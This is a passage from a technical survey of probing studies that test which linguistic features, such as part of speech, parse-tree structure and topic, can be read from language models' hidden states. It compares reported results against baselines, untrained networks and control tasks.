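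A good score on ambiguous words still doesn't require much syntax. In "the report" and "they report", the previous word is enough to choose the tag. Hidden Markov models, an older kind of tagger, use how likely each tag is to follow another and how likely each word is given its tag. According to Jurafsky and Martin, they reach about 97 percent accuracy on English, much like BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in hidden words. Tagging in context therefore requires syntax, but mostly knowledge of which categories tend to appear next to each other.

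A word's part of speech can also depend on the words after it. "Reports" is a verb in "The company reports losses" and a noun in "The company reports were late". A left-to-right language model has the same hidden state at "reports" in both sentences, so any probe on that state must give the same tag. When Belinkov and colleagues switched to encoders that read in both directions, accuracy on the first layer rose from 92.0 to 93.3 percent. Access to later words probably explains part of this improvement. A left-to-right model can fall short of 97 percent because some of the evidence comes after the word being tagged.

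### Structure missing from the tags

Even a perfect set of tags leaves most of a sentence's structure open.

- Attachment: in "She read the report on the train", she may have been on the train or the report may have been about it. In the first case "on the train" modifies "read", and in the second it modifies "report". Both readings have the tags PRON VERB DET NOUN ADP DET NOUN.
- Constituency, the grouping of words into phrases: in "old reports and letters", the letters may or may not be old. The tags are the same either way.
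- Long-distance agreement: in "The report on the losses was late", the verb agrees with "report" and not with the nearer noun "losses". Penn tags mark one noun as singular and the other as plural, but don't identify the subject. They also have the same tag, VBD, for "was" and "were".

A probe could get all these tags right from hidden states that contain no information about any of the three. Testing for syntax in this broader sense requires labels that depend on the parse tree.

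### Labels from higher in the parse tree

In *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) predicted each word's part-of-speech tag and the labels of the three nearest phrases above it in the parse tree, which they call its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. In "These cats live in that house", the word "house" is a noun. Its parent is the noun phrase "that house", its grandparent is the prepositional phrase "in that house", and its great-grandparent is the verb phrase "live in that house".

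Their language model had two four-layer LSTMs, one for each reading direction, and they joined the two hidden states at each layer. The probe had one hidden layer of 300 units. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the word embeddings as layer 0.

| Label | Per-word baseline | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
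| Parent | 81.9 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 71.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 59.7 |

The language model encodes some structure that a table of words can't provide. On layer 2, accuracy on the grandparent label is 24 points above the per-word baseline. That accuracy is also close to the 79.2 percent that Blevins and colleagues got from the same layer of a dependency parser, a network trained to produce syntactic trees and given correct part-of-speech tags.

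The same table shows that part of speech is a poor guide to this structure. Layers 1 and 4 differ by less than a point on part of speech but by almost 13 points on the great-grandparent label. Layer 1 beats the baseline by nearly three points on part of speech and by only two on the great-grandparent label.

Part-of-speech accuracy alone can also make a layer appear to have lost syntactic information that it still has. Blevins and colleagues probed a network trained for semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom. On its last layer, part-of-speech accuracy dropped to 53.9 percent, below the baseline of 88.0, but accuracy on the grandparent label was 63.3 percent, nine points above its baseline.

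Blevins and colleagues write that deeper layers correspond to higher levels of the syntax tree in all their networks. In the network for semantic roles, part of speech is predicted best from layer 1, the parent label from layer 2, and the grandparent and great-grandparent labels from layer 3. In the language model, however, all four are predicted best from layer 2. A weaker version of the claim holds there, since labels lower in the tree get a larger share of their improvement from the first layer. The first layer supplies 65 percent of the total improvement between layer 0 and layer 2 for part of speech, 54 percent for the parent, 39 percent for the grandparent and 21 percent for the great-grandparent.

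They also trained a probe to decide whether two words are directly linked in the dependency tree, which connects each word to the word it depends on. Half of the pairs were linked, and the other half combined a word with a random word from the same sentence. Accuracy on the language model rose from 62 percent on layer 0 to 80 percent on layer 3. Linked words are often next to each other and random pairs usually are not, so a probe could classify many pairs correctly just by estimating the distance between the words.

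### Recovering a whole tree

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a layer's hidden states contain complete dependency trees. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In their tree format, if "on the train" modifies "read", the distance from "read" to "on" is 1. If it modifies "report", the distance is 2, because the path goes through "report". Tree distances therefore distinguish the two readings, even though their tags are identical.

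The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that transforms the hidden states before measuring the distance between them:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training chooses the $B$ that makes these squared distances match the tree distances $d_T$ as closely as possible over all sentences $s$ in a parsed corpus:

$$\min_B\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|d_T(i,j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\right|$$

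Dividing by the square of the sentence length $|s|$ prevents long sentences, which have many more word pairs, from dominating the result.

The probe uses squared distances because ordinary ones can't fit most trees. Suppose a verb has three dependents. Each is one link from the verb and two from the other dependents. With ordinary distances, any two dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three. Squared distances allow each dependent to lie in its own perpendicular direction from the verb, so the squared distance between any two is $1^2+1^2=2$. Saphra credits this explanation to Reif and colleagues (2019).

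Hewitt and Manning recovered a tree for a new sentence by connecting all its words with the links that had the smallest total distance. They counted how many of these links were in the correct tree, ignoring direction and punctuation.

| Representation | Correct links, percent |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, with no probe | 48.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 |
| Untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's layer 0 | 59.8 |
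| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The simple chain shows that almost half of the links in English connect neighbouring words. The untrained LSTM adds 11 points, mostly through simple departures from the chain, so the best measure of what ELMo learned is the 17-point gap between the untrained and trained LSTMs. Hewitt and Manning also trained a second probe to predict a word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector. It found the sentence's root 86.5 percent of the time on ELMo's first LSTM layer, compared with 64.4 percent on the untrained LSTM.

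ELMo's layer 0 is the clearest case against using tags as a stand-in for syntax, because its vectors support accurate tagging but could not contain a tree. Liu and colleagues' linear probe tagged 93.3 percent of words correctly from this layer, but the structural probe recovered only 26.8 percent of links, far fewer than the chain baseline. The two studies may have used different versions of ELMo, but this is unlikely to matter, because layer 0 has no information about context or word order in any version.

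The structural probe is deliberately strict, so it could miss a tree that no single linear transformation reveals. Hewitt and Manning expect a deep network used as a probe to recover more links. Accuracy over all links also has the same weakness as accuracy over all words, since easy links between neighbours make up much of the total. A separate score for ambiguous attachments, such as "on the train", would be more informative.

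### Semantic tags and the order of layers

Belinkov and colleagues (2018) are often cited for the claim that recurrent networks represent part of speech in lower layers and meaning in higher ones. They trained four-layer LSTMs to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, using two million sentences from United Nations documents. They then probed the encoders for 34 Penn part-of-speech tags and 66 semantic tags.

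The semantic tags mark distinctions that part-of-speech tags do not. "Herself" is always a pronoun, for example, but it is reflexive in "Sarah bought herself a book" and emphatic in "Sarah herself bought a book". A comma can mark a conjunction, a disjunction or an apposition. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five target languages.

| Tags and encoder | Per-word baseline | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
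|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, left to right | 92.0 | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Part of speech, both directions | 92.0 | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Semantic, left to right | 82.0 | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Semantic, both directions | 82.0 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

The averages fit the claim, but the differences are small. In the left-to-right encoders, semantic accuracy rises by 0.4 points from layer 1 to layer 4, and part-of-speech accuracy falls by 0.1. The semantic improvement is statistically significant for every target language except Chinese. Part-of-speech accuracy is highest on layer 1 for Arabic, Russian and Chinese, but on layer 4 for French and Spanish. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that part-of-speech information may stay useful in the upper layers for French and Spanish because these languages are closer to English.

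The individual semantic tags give the claim better support. Layer 4 improved most on discourse relations, such as whether "after" introduces a clause, which depend on a longer stretch of text. Layer 1 was better for negation and modal words such as "not", "must" and "might". These words are few and mostly unambiguous, so a probe can memorize them. The difference between layers may therefore depend more on how much context a label requires than on whether the label is syntactic or semantic.

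The gap between scores and baselines is larger than the gap between layers. In the left-to-right encoders, semantic tagging scores about six points above its per-word baseline, while part-of-speech tagging scores about the same as its baseline, so semantic tagging is better evidence of contextual knowledge in these networks.

### Transformers and newer recurrent models

In more recent work, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 mostly larger transformers, from BERT to models with about eight billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer on every layer. The probes predicted a word's lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Inflection overlaps with the finer Penn tags. The texts came from Universal Dependencies treebanks in English, Chinese, German,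 French, Russian and Turkish.

In English, the linear probes were 90 to 100 percent accurate on inflection in nearly every layer. Accuracy was above 90 percent in most layers for the other languages except Turkish, where it was between 80 and 90. Lexeme accuracy started high and fell in deeper layers, dropping from 95 to 25 percent in Turkish. Most errors on inflection involved rare verb forms, comparatives and superlatives.

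In the recurrent language models of 2018 and 2019, by contrast, accuracy on the current tag usually fell towards the top layers. The design of transformers may partly explain the difference, since each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, where information from lower layers can persist. Li and Subramani found that probes on the residual stream did better than probes on the outputs of attention. However, the residual stream doesn't preserve all information equally well, because the lexeme becomes harder to recover from it in higher layers.

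They also measured selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy when each distinct word has a fixed random label. It was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes. The inflection probes therefore did more than memorize arbitrary labels for words, but this doesn't show that they used context. A vector that records the ending "-ed" would make past tense easy to predict but wouldn't help with random labels, so selectivity would be high even without context. As with part of speech, testing for context would require a per-word baseline and a separate score for ambiguous forms such as "put", which can be present or past.

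Newer recurrent designs raise the question of which vector to probe. Mamba, a model with a recurrent state of fixed size, decides at each word what to keep and what to discard. At position $t$ it holds a state $h_t$, a matrix of numbers, and computes its output from it:

$$y_t=C_t h_t$$

The matrix $C_t$ depends on the current input. Probing studies of LSTMs usually use the hidden state rather than the cell state, and a study of Mamba must similarly choose between $y_t$ and $h_t$.

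*Lost in State Space* (2026) shows that this choice can decide the result. The study probed frozen sentence representations from a 130-million-parameter Mamba model on five language tasks, which did not include part of speech. Probes on the raw final state failed, always predicting the most common class. The representations of unrelated sentences also pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. These results concern whole sentences, so they don't predict how well a probe could tag single words from $y_t$. But a failed part-of-speech probe on $h_t$ would be weak evidence that Mamba doesn't encode part of speech. The same caution applies to RWKV and xLSTM, two other recent recurrent designs, because they also keep a memory separate from the output they pass to the next layer.

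## Wikipedia article identity as a stand-in for topic

Topic has no standard annotation comparable to part-of-speech tags, so Saphra and Lopez used the source article as the label. This is a reasonable guide to topic when the article is long and about a single subject. But a tagger can also identify an article by its names or spelling, and it can predict the wrong article on the right topic.

### The hundred longest articles

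Saphra and Lopez took the 100 longest articles in Wikipedia and randomly divided the text into 70 percent for training (665,000 words), 10 percent for development (97,000 words) and 20 percent for testing (191,000 words). On average, each article contributes about 6,650 words to the training text and 1,910 to the test text.

Document classification experiments usually test on documents that were kept out of the training text. That is impossible here because each article is its own class, and a tagger cannot learn to output the label "Trains" without training on text from that article. Every article must therefore appear in both the training text and the test text, so the tagger can use anything that the two parts of an article share, such as a surname or an editor's favourite phrase. The task does not test whether the tagger can classify a new article about railways as being about trains.

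Saphra and Lopez do not say whether they split the articles by sentence or into longer passages. Splitting by sentence would make the task easier, because the sentences around a test sentence would often be in the training text, and neighbouring sentences tend to share names and phrases. If the test text were the last fifth of each article, it would more often include people and subplots that were not in the training text.

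The language model was also trained on these articles, because Saphra and Lopez took the tagging text from its training data. They warn that this may make the two networks more similar. The model went through its training text 50 times, so it could have learned some of the wording of particular articles. Articles that neither network was trained on would give a cleaner test of topic.

### The difficulty of the task in bits

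The topic tagger's 37 percent accuracy is hard to compare with the part-of-speech tagger's 93 percent, because the topic tagger chooses among 100 articles and the part-of-speech tagger among only 17 coarse tags. Perplexity allows a fairer comparison. A perplexity of $P$ corresponds to $\log_2 P$ bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick one of $P$ equally likely options. For topic, Saphra and Lopez report a perplexity of 81.6 with shuffled labels, 16.3 for the current label and 19.1 for the next. The table converts their figures to bits.

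| Label | Shuffled labels | Current | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (100 articles) | 6.35 | 4.03 | 4.26 |
| Coarse part of speech (17 tags) | 3.15 | 0.26 | 2.10 |

Reading the text reduces the tagger's uncertainty about the current article by 2.32 bits (37 percent) and about the current part of speech by 2.89 bits (92 percent).

For the next label, uncertainty falls by about 2.1 bits for topic and 1.05 bits for part of speech, a third of the total in both cases. Topic is therefore harder only when the tagger labels the word it has just read. This matters because Saphra and Lopez base their main comparison on taggers for the next label.

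The shuffled figures only approximate the uncertainty that a tagger starts with. A tagger trained on shuffled labels can learn how common each label is, but the words tell it nothing more. If it learned these frequencies exactly, its loss would equal the entropy of the labels:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of words with label $k$. A real tagger also memorizes accidental pairings of words and labels, which raises its loss on new text, so the true entropy is probably a little below 6.35 bits. The entropy would be 6.64 bits if all 100 articles had the same length, but the tagger with shuffled labels got 5 percent right instead of 1, which suggests that the longest article makes up about a twentieth of the text. Rounding adds some error too, since a reported perplexity of 1.2 could be anything from 1.15 to 1.25, or 0.20 to 0.32 bits.

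### Articles that do not match topics

An article label can be more specific than a topic. Suppose the hundred articles include one on a war and another on its longest campaign. A sentence about a shortage of ammunition could come from either. A tagger that identifies the topic but can't distinguish the two articles has to guess, and half of its guesses will count as errors.

An article on a country has the opposite problem. It may cover history, climate, the economy and sport, and a sentence about rainfall resembles the climate section of another country's article more than a paragraph about the national football team. To label the rainfall sentence and the football paragraph as the same article, the tagger must find what they have in common, which may be little more than the country's name. Very long articles are especially likely to cover several subjects, so choosing the longest ones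 probably made this worse.

The tagger could also identify an article by its style, which has nothing to do with topic. One article may use "colour" and "per cent" and another "color" and "percent". Saphra and Lopez lowercased the text, which removes differences in capitalization but not in spelling or phrasing. If one of the articles is a chronology, the tagger could recognize it from how its sentences begin.

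### Identifying an article from a few names

A simple classifier based on word counts shows how much names can help. Naive Bayes ignores word order and multiplies the probabilities of the words in each article $a$:

$$P(a\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)\;\propto\;P(a)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{count}(w_i,a)+1}{N_a+V}$$

$N_a$ is the number of training words in the article, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Adding 1 to each count prevents a single unseen word from ruling out an article.

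In a hypothetical example, a classifier chooses among 100 equally likely articles of 6,650 words each, with a vocabulary of 20,000. The surname "Hartley" occurs 30 times in one article and never in the other 99. Its probability is 31/26,650 in the first article and 1/26,650 in each of the others, so each occurrence in a passage multiplies the odds of the first article over any other by 31. The word "goal" occurs ten times in each of 20 articles on football and never in the other 80. The table shows the classifier's probabilities, in percent, for passages that contain one of these words once, twice or three times, ignoring all other words.

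| Occurrences | "Hartley": probability of its article | "Goal": probability that the article is about football | "Goal": probability of any one football article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 73 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 91 | 97 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 5.0 |

A classifier can soon identify the topic from the word "goal", but that word cannot raise its accuracy on article identity above 5 percent, because 20 articles fit equally well. The classifier can identify the article after two or three occurrences of the surname Hartley, even if it has no information about what Hartley did.

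Saphra and Lopez's tagger reduced uncertainty about the article by 2.32 bits and was right 37 percent of the time. If the hundred articles covered five subjects with 20 articles each, a tagger that could identify only the subject would achieve the same reduction, $\log_2 5$ bits, but would be right only 5 percent of the time. Either their articles were mostly about different subjects, or their tagger also used clues specific to single articles. Both are probably true to some extent.

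Saphra and Lopez filtered out rare words, which makes names a weaker clue to the article but does not remove the clue entirely. They dropped every sentence containing a word that occurred fewer than 100 times in their Wikipedia text, then replaced any remaining word that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training set with an "unknown" marker. This would remove a name that occurred only 30 times, all in one article. But a common surname passes the filter because many people across Wikipedia share it, and it may still occur in only one of the hundred articles.

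Language models, or at least transformers, represent which entities a text mentions. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), linear probes identified the entity behind a mention with an F1 score of about 0.9, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. The best layers were about a fifth of the way up, such as layers 6 to 8 in Llama 2 7B. A probe on a layer that distinguishes entities this well could score highly on article identity even if the layer represented topic poorly.

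### Masking rare words

One could measure how much names contribute by masking them in the training and test text and retraining the tagger. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on transformers in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, using abstracts of scientific papers from six fields: computer science, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics. A field is a better topic label than an article because it covers thousands of texts by different people, and a name from one abstract seldom helps identify the field of another.

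They ran up to 20,000 abstracts per field through 11 language models and saved the hidden state at the last token of each abstract. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they then looked for a flat boundary that completely separates the abstracts of one field from those of the other. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found one for every pair. In GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, they found none, although the best flat boundaries put 96.7 percent of the abstracts on the correct side on average. Separation generally improved towards the top layers.

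Saglam and colleagues then masked the rarest words first, raising a frequency threshold from 0 to 99 percent. In the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B and a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a threshold of 10 percent. The other pairs remained highly separable up to 50 or 60 percent. Rare words thus matter most when two subjects are close together, as with the war and its campaign. Ordinary vocabulary and phrasing provide much of the evidence for telling more distant subjects apart.

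The masking was incomplete. Saglam and colleagues note that rarity is only a rough guide, since "genome" is frequent in biology and absent from physics. Many ordinary words that are typical of a field would also survive a threshold based on overall frequency. Finding a boundary is also weaker evidence in a wide layer, because a flat boundary can fit a given set of points more easily when there are more dimensions. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so part of the difference between the models may come from width alone. A boundary that fits one set of abstracts perfectly could still misclassify new ones.

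### How far back an LSTM remembers

Function words such as "in" and "that" are as common in an article on pets as in one on trains, so the tagger can label them correctly only by using information from earlier words. In the companion paper, Saphra and Lopez describe nouns, verbs and other open word classes as essential for modelling topic. Scoring function words separately would therefore be informative, much as scoring ambiguous words separately is for part of speech, but they report only overall accuracy.

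An LSTM can retain information over many words only if its forget gate stays close to 1. If the gate is 0.9 at every word, only half a percent of an entry in the cell state remains after 50 words. Keeping half of the entry requires an average gate value of about 0.986 over 50 words and about 0.997 over 200 words.

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier text LSTM language models use. They trained three-layer models on news articles from the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At test time, they shortened, reordered or replaced the earlier text and recorded how much worse the models predicted the next word.

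| Distance back from the predicted word | What affects the prediction |
|---|---|
| Up to about 20 words | The exact order of words, function words included |
| About 20 to 50 words | Which content words occurred, and roughly in what order |
| About 50 to 200 words | Which words occurred, but not their order |
| More than about 200 words | Very little |

The last boundary is an average, and the distance varies with the dataset and the word being predicted. Perplexity rose by only 1 percent when the models were given just the last 150 words on the news articles or the last 250 words on Wikipedia. The models used only the last 10 words to predict determiners, but text more than 200 words back still helped them predict infrequent words.

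The evidence that the model remembers topic comes from changing the words more than 50 positions back. Shuffling them made no difference, but replacing them with random text from the training set made the predictions worse. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the model keeps distant text as a rough semantic field or topic. Their test on repeated words supports this. When the next word had appeared earlier, but only more than 50 words back, deleting its earlier occurrences raised perplexity by 2 percent, while deleting all of the distant text raised it by 12 percent. The model therefore relied much more on the surrounding distant text than on a memory of the word itself.

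The models were not trained on damaged text, so all of these increases are probably larger than the value of the missing information. The distances may also differ for Saphra and Lopez's language model, which had two layers and was trained on sequences of 35 words, half the length that Khandelwal and colleagues normally used. In principle, a network trained on shorter sequences may learn to use less of the distant context. But when Khandelwal and colleagues varied sequence length and model size, the distances hardly changed.

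These results suggest that the topic tagger and the language model retain different information. The tagger's training rewards it for retaining "Hartley", since the name identifies the article. Predicting most words requires a general sense of the subject, and the language model retains distant names only weakly. This could be one reason Saphra and Lopez found less agreement between the two networks on topic than on part of speech.

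The tagger doesn't seem to have used long stretches of text. 200 consecutive words from an article usually include enough distinctive words for even naive Bayes to identify it, so a tagger that read each article's 1,910 test words in order should have scored well above 37 percent. Perhaps the random split broke the articles into separate sentences, or perhaps the tagger lost earlier context too quickly. Saphra and Lopez describe the task as a test of "the global topic of the sentence", which fits the first explanation. If so, the tagger had to identify each article from about a sentence of text.

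### Newsgroups and topic mixtures

Other researchers have used labels that cover many documents. The 20 Newsgroups corpus contains about 18,000 posts from 20 internet discussion groups, and the group serves as the topic. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) applied these labels to single tokens, as Saphra and Lopez did with article labels. Because each group has hundreds of posts, a researcher can test on posts that were not in the training text. Some of the earlier problems remain, because regular contributors have signatures and habits that a classifier can learn, and a few groups cover closely related subjects, such as the hardware of two kinds of computer.

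A topic model can describe a document as a mixture instead of giving it a single label. The most widely used one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats a topic as a list of probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary. A topic about weather gives high probability to "storm" and "winds". LDA assumes that a document came about in three steps:

1. Draw the document's mixture of topics $\theta$, for example 70 percent war and 30 percent politics.
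2. For each word, draw a topic from the mixture.
3. Draw the word from that topic's list.

Training infers the topics and each article's mixture of them from the words. Two articles on the same subject get similar mixtures, and an article on a country can be part climate and part sport, so this measure handles both cases where articles and topics don't match.

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, give a mathematical reason to expect such mixtures in a language model. If the order of the words had no effect on the probability of a text, the probability of the next word would be

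$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,d\theta$$

The last factor describes what can be inferred about the mixture from the words so far. A model that predicts the next word perfectly would thus make the same predictions as one that first infers the mixture. Zhang and colleagues argue that word order, though it matters in real text, matters little for topic. Khandelwal and colleagues' results support this for words more than 50 positions back. The equation applies only to the predictions and doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find the mixture in the hidden states, so Zhang and colleagues tested this separately.

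They trained LDA on a corpus and computed one vector per document from a frozen language model, usually the hidden state at the last token or the average over all tokens. They then trained a linear probe to predict each document's LDA mixture from its vector. The table shows the percentage of documents for which the probe's largest topic matched LDA's. WikiText-103 is a collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles.

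| Language model | 20 Newsgroups, 20 topics | WikiText-103, 20 topics | WikiText-103, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3 | 58.1 | 32.9 |
| BERT | 56.3 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-2 | 61.4 | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6 | 87.3 | 70.4 |

Training clearly adds information about topic, but on Wikipedia with 20 topics, a network with random weights already gets 58 percent because its vectors preserve a good deal about which words occurred. LDA computes its mixtures from word counts, so a vector that roughly keeps those counts will do fairly well.

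Experiments on artificial data with known topics gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues generated 100-word documents from five topics and trained a small transformer to predict the next word. A probe on the transformer found the main topic in 82.8 percent of documents. A plain table of word vectors, trained together with its probe to predict the topics, reached 85.8 percent without any language model. To check that the transformer had learned more than the identity of each word, they repeated the experiment with five sets of topics and tested every model on every set. Probes worked well only on the set of topics used to train the transformer. This is good evidence that next-word prediction had organized the transformer's vectors by topic.

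On the newsgroup posts, Zhang and colleagues also probed hidden states at 100 relative positions in the text. The probes did better at positions where the language model predicted words better, even after allowing for the position itself and the overall difficulty of the post. One would expect this if the model used topic to predict words, but clear, informative text at a position could also improve both scores independently.

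A probe for LDA mixtures measures agreement with LDA, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may divide text into topics differently. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) offers a possible alternative. The method feeds the final-layer hidden state at the end of a prompt into a topic model and trains the topic model to match the language model's predictions over the vocabulary. The topic model has to express those predictions through a small number of topic proportions. The method is designed to produce better topic models, but researchers could also use the proportions as labels for probes. The labels would reflect distinctions that affect the language model's predictions, and two articles with the same effect on those predictions would no longer count as different topics.

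## How much of a probe's score comes from the representation

Suppose a probe on a recurrent language model gets 93 percent of current part-of-speech tags right, slightly more than the per-word baseline of about 92 percent on newspaper text. But in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained a probe on an LSTM with random weights, and it scored even higher, at 93.8 percent. That LSTM had learned nothing, so the score came from the words in the text and from what the probe learned during training. Researchers have since proposed several ways to separate these contributions from the language model's own.

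### Four training tasks and an untrained network

Zhang and Bowman wanted to know which training task teaches an LSTM the most syntax. Earlier studies had compared networks trained on different texts, so a difference between two networks could come from the texts instead of the tasks. Zhang and Bowman trained two-layer LSTMs of the same size on the same English-German collection, using four tasks:

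- Language modelling: predict the next word. They trained one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left and joined their hidden states, as in ELMo.
- Translation: read an English sentence and write it in German.
- Skip-thought: read a sentence and write a neighbouring sentence from the same text.
- Autoencoding: read a sentence and write the same sentence.

Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and took one hidden state at a time as input. It predicted the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the Penn Treebank's Wall Street Journal text and, in a second experiment, 1,327 supertags. A supertag describes what a word combines with. In "she was running the office", for example, the supertag of "running" shows that it takes a noun phrase to its right and a subject to its left. A sentence's supertags leave only a few possible parses, so predicting them tests syntax more thoroughly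 than predicting part-of-speech tags does.

The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, on the better recurrent layer of networks trained on 5 million sentences. Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on all the labelled text and again on 1 percent of it, about 400 sentences.

| Network | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
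| Language model, both directions | 96.6 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Autoencoder | 92.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| Untrained | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Per-word baseline | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

Language modelling gave the best results on both kinds of label. A language model trained on 1 million sentences beat a translation model trained on 5 million and a skip-thought model trained on 63 million. Zhang and Bowman point out that a language model makes a prediction at every word, much as a tagger does, which may give it an advantage on these tests.

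With all the labelled data, the best language model, trained on 15 million sentences, reached 97.0 percent on part of speech and 93.1 percent on supertags, only about 3 and 8 points more than the untrained network. The autoencoder did worse than the untrained network, so its training had made its hidden states less useful for tagging. With 1 percent of the labelled data, the gap between the language model and the untrained network grew to about 20 points on both tasks. The untrained network also fell below the per-word baseline, by 7 points on part of speech but by only 0.3 on supertags.

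An untrained baseline is only fair if it receives the same words as the trained model, so a left-to-right language model should be compared with an untrained left-to-right network. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network read in both directions. Their left-to-right language models got at most 84.9 percent on supertags, half a point less than the untrained network, even after training on 63 million sentences. This doesn't show that the language models learned no syntax, because the untrained network also had access to the later words in each sentence.

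The untrained network is also a useful baseline for comparing layers. Its first layer scored 93.8 percent on part of speech and its second about 90.5. The architecture alone can therefore cause a drop from the first layer to the second, so a drop in a trained network is not enough to show that training put part of speech in the lower layer. In the language model trained on 5 million sentences, the first layer scored 96.2 percent and the second 96.6, so training added about 2.4 points to the first layer and 6 to the second.

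### Recovering the neighbouring words

An LSTM with random weights still computes each hidden state from the current word and its neighbours. It scrambles them in the same way every time, so "report" gets one vector after "the" and another after "they". Zhang and Bowman suspected that a large probe memorizes which scrambled vectors go with which tags, which works if its training text contains similar combinations of words. Four hundred sentences, 1 percent of the data, contain too few of these combinations, which would explain the steep fall in the probe's score at that size.

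To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away from the hidden state. In "I love NLP", for example, a probe might receive the hidden state at "NLP" and have to identify "I", two positions back. The possible answers were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes on the untrained LSTM did better than probes on any of the trained networks. In both trained and untrained networks, the first layer was better for immediate neighbours and the second was usually better for more distant words.

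The trained networks kept less information about which words were nearby but still gave better tags. Their advantage therefore can't come from remembering the neighbouring words better, and Zhang and Bowman rightly conclude that it comes from syntactic features. Their explanation for the untrained network's high score is plausible but less certain, because the test shows only that its hidden states contain information about the neighbouring words, not that the tagging probe used it. One could check this by scoring test words separately according to whether the same word and neighbours appeared in the probe's training text. If Zhang and Bowman are right, the untrained network should do much worse on the new combinations.

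### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also memorize single words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well it does so by giving every word type a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The control labels for the sentence about cats might look like this:

| | These | cats | live | in | that | house |
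|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | DET | NOUN | VERB | ADP | DET | NOUN |
| Control label | VERB | DET | NOUN | NOUN | ADP | VERB |

A word has the same control label everywhere it appears. "That" is a determiner in "that house" and a pronoun in "the cats that live there", but its control label is ADP in both. Hewitt and Liang drew the labels at random in proportion to how common each tag is in the real text, so guessing works about as well on the control task as on real part-of-speech tagging. Because the labels have no connection to grammar, a probe can only learn them word by word. Words missing from the training text therefore limit the highest possible accuracy. If 97 percent of the test words occurred in the training text and guessing gets 13 percent of the others right, no probe can be expected to exceed $0.97+0.03\times0.13$, or about 97.4 percent.

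Li and Subramani also measured selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the control labels. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first LSTM layer of ELMo, again with the Penn tags. The table shows the results in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, compressed to 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
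| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

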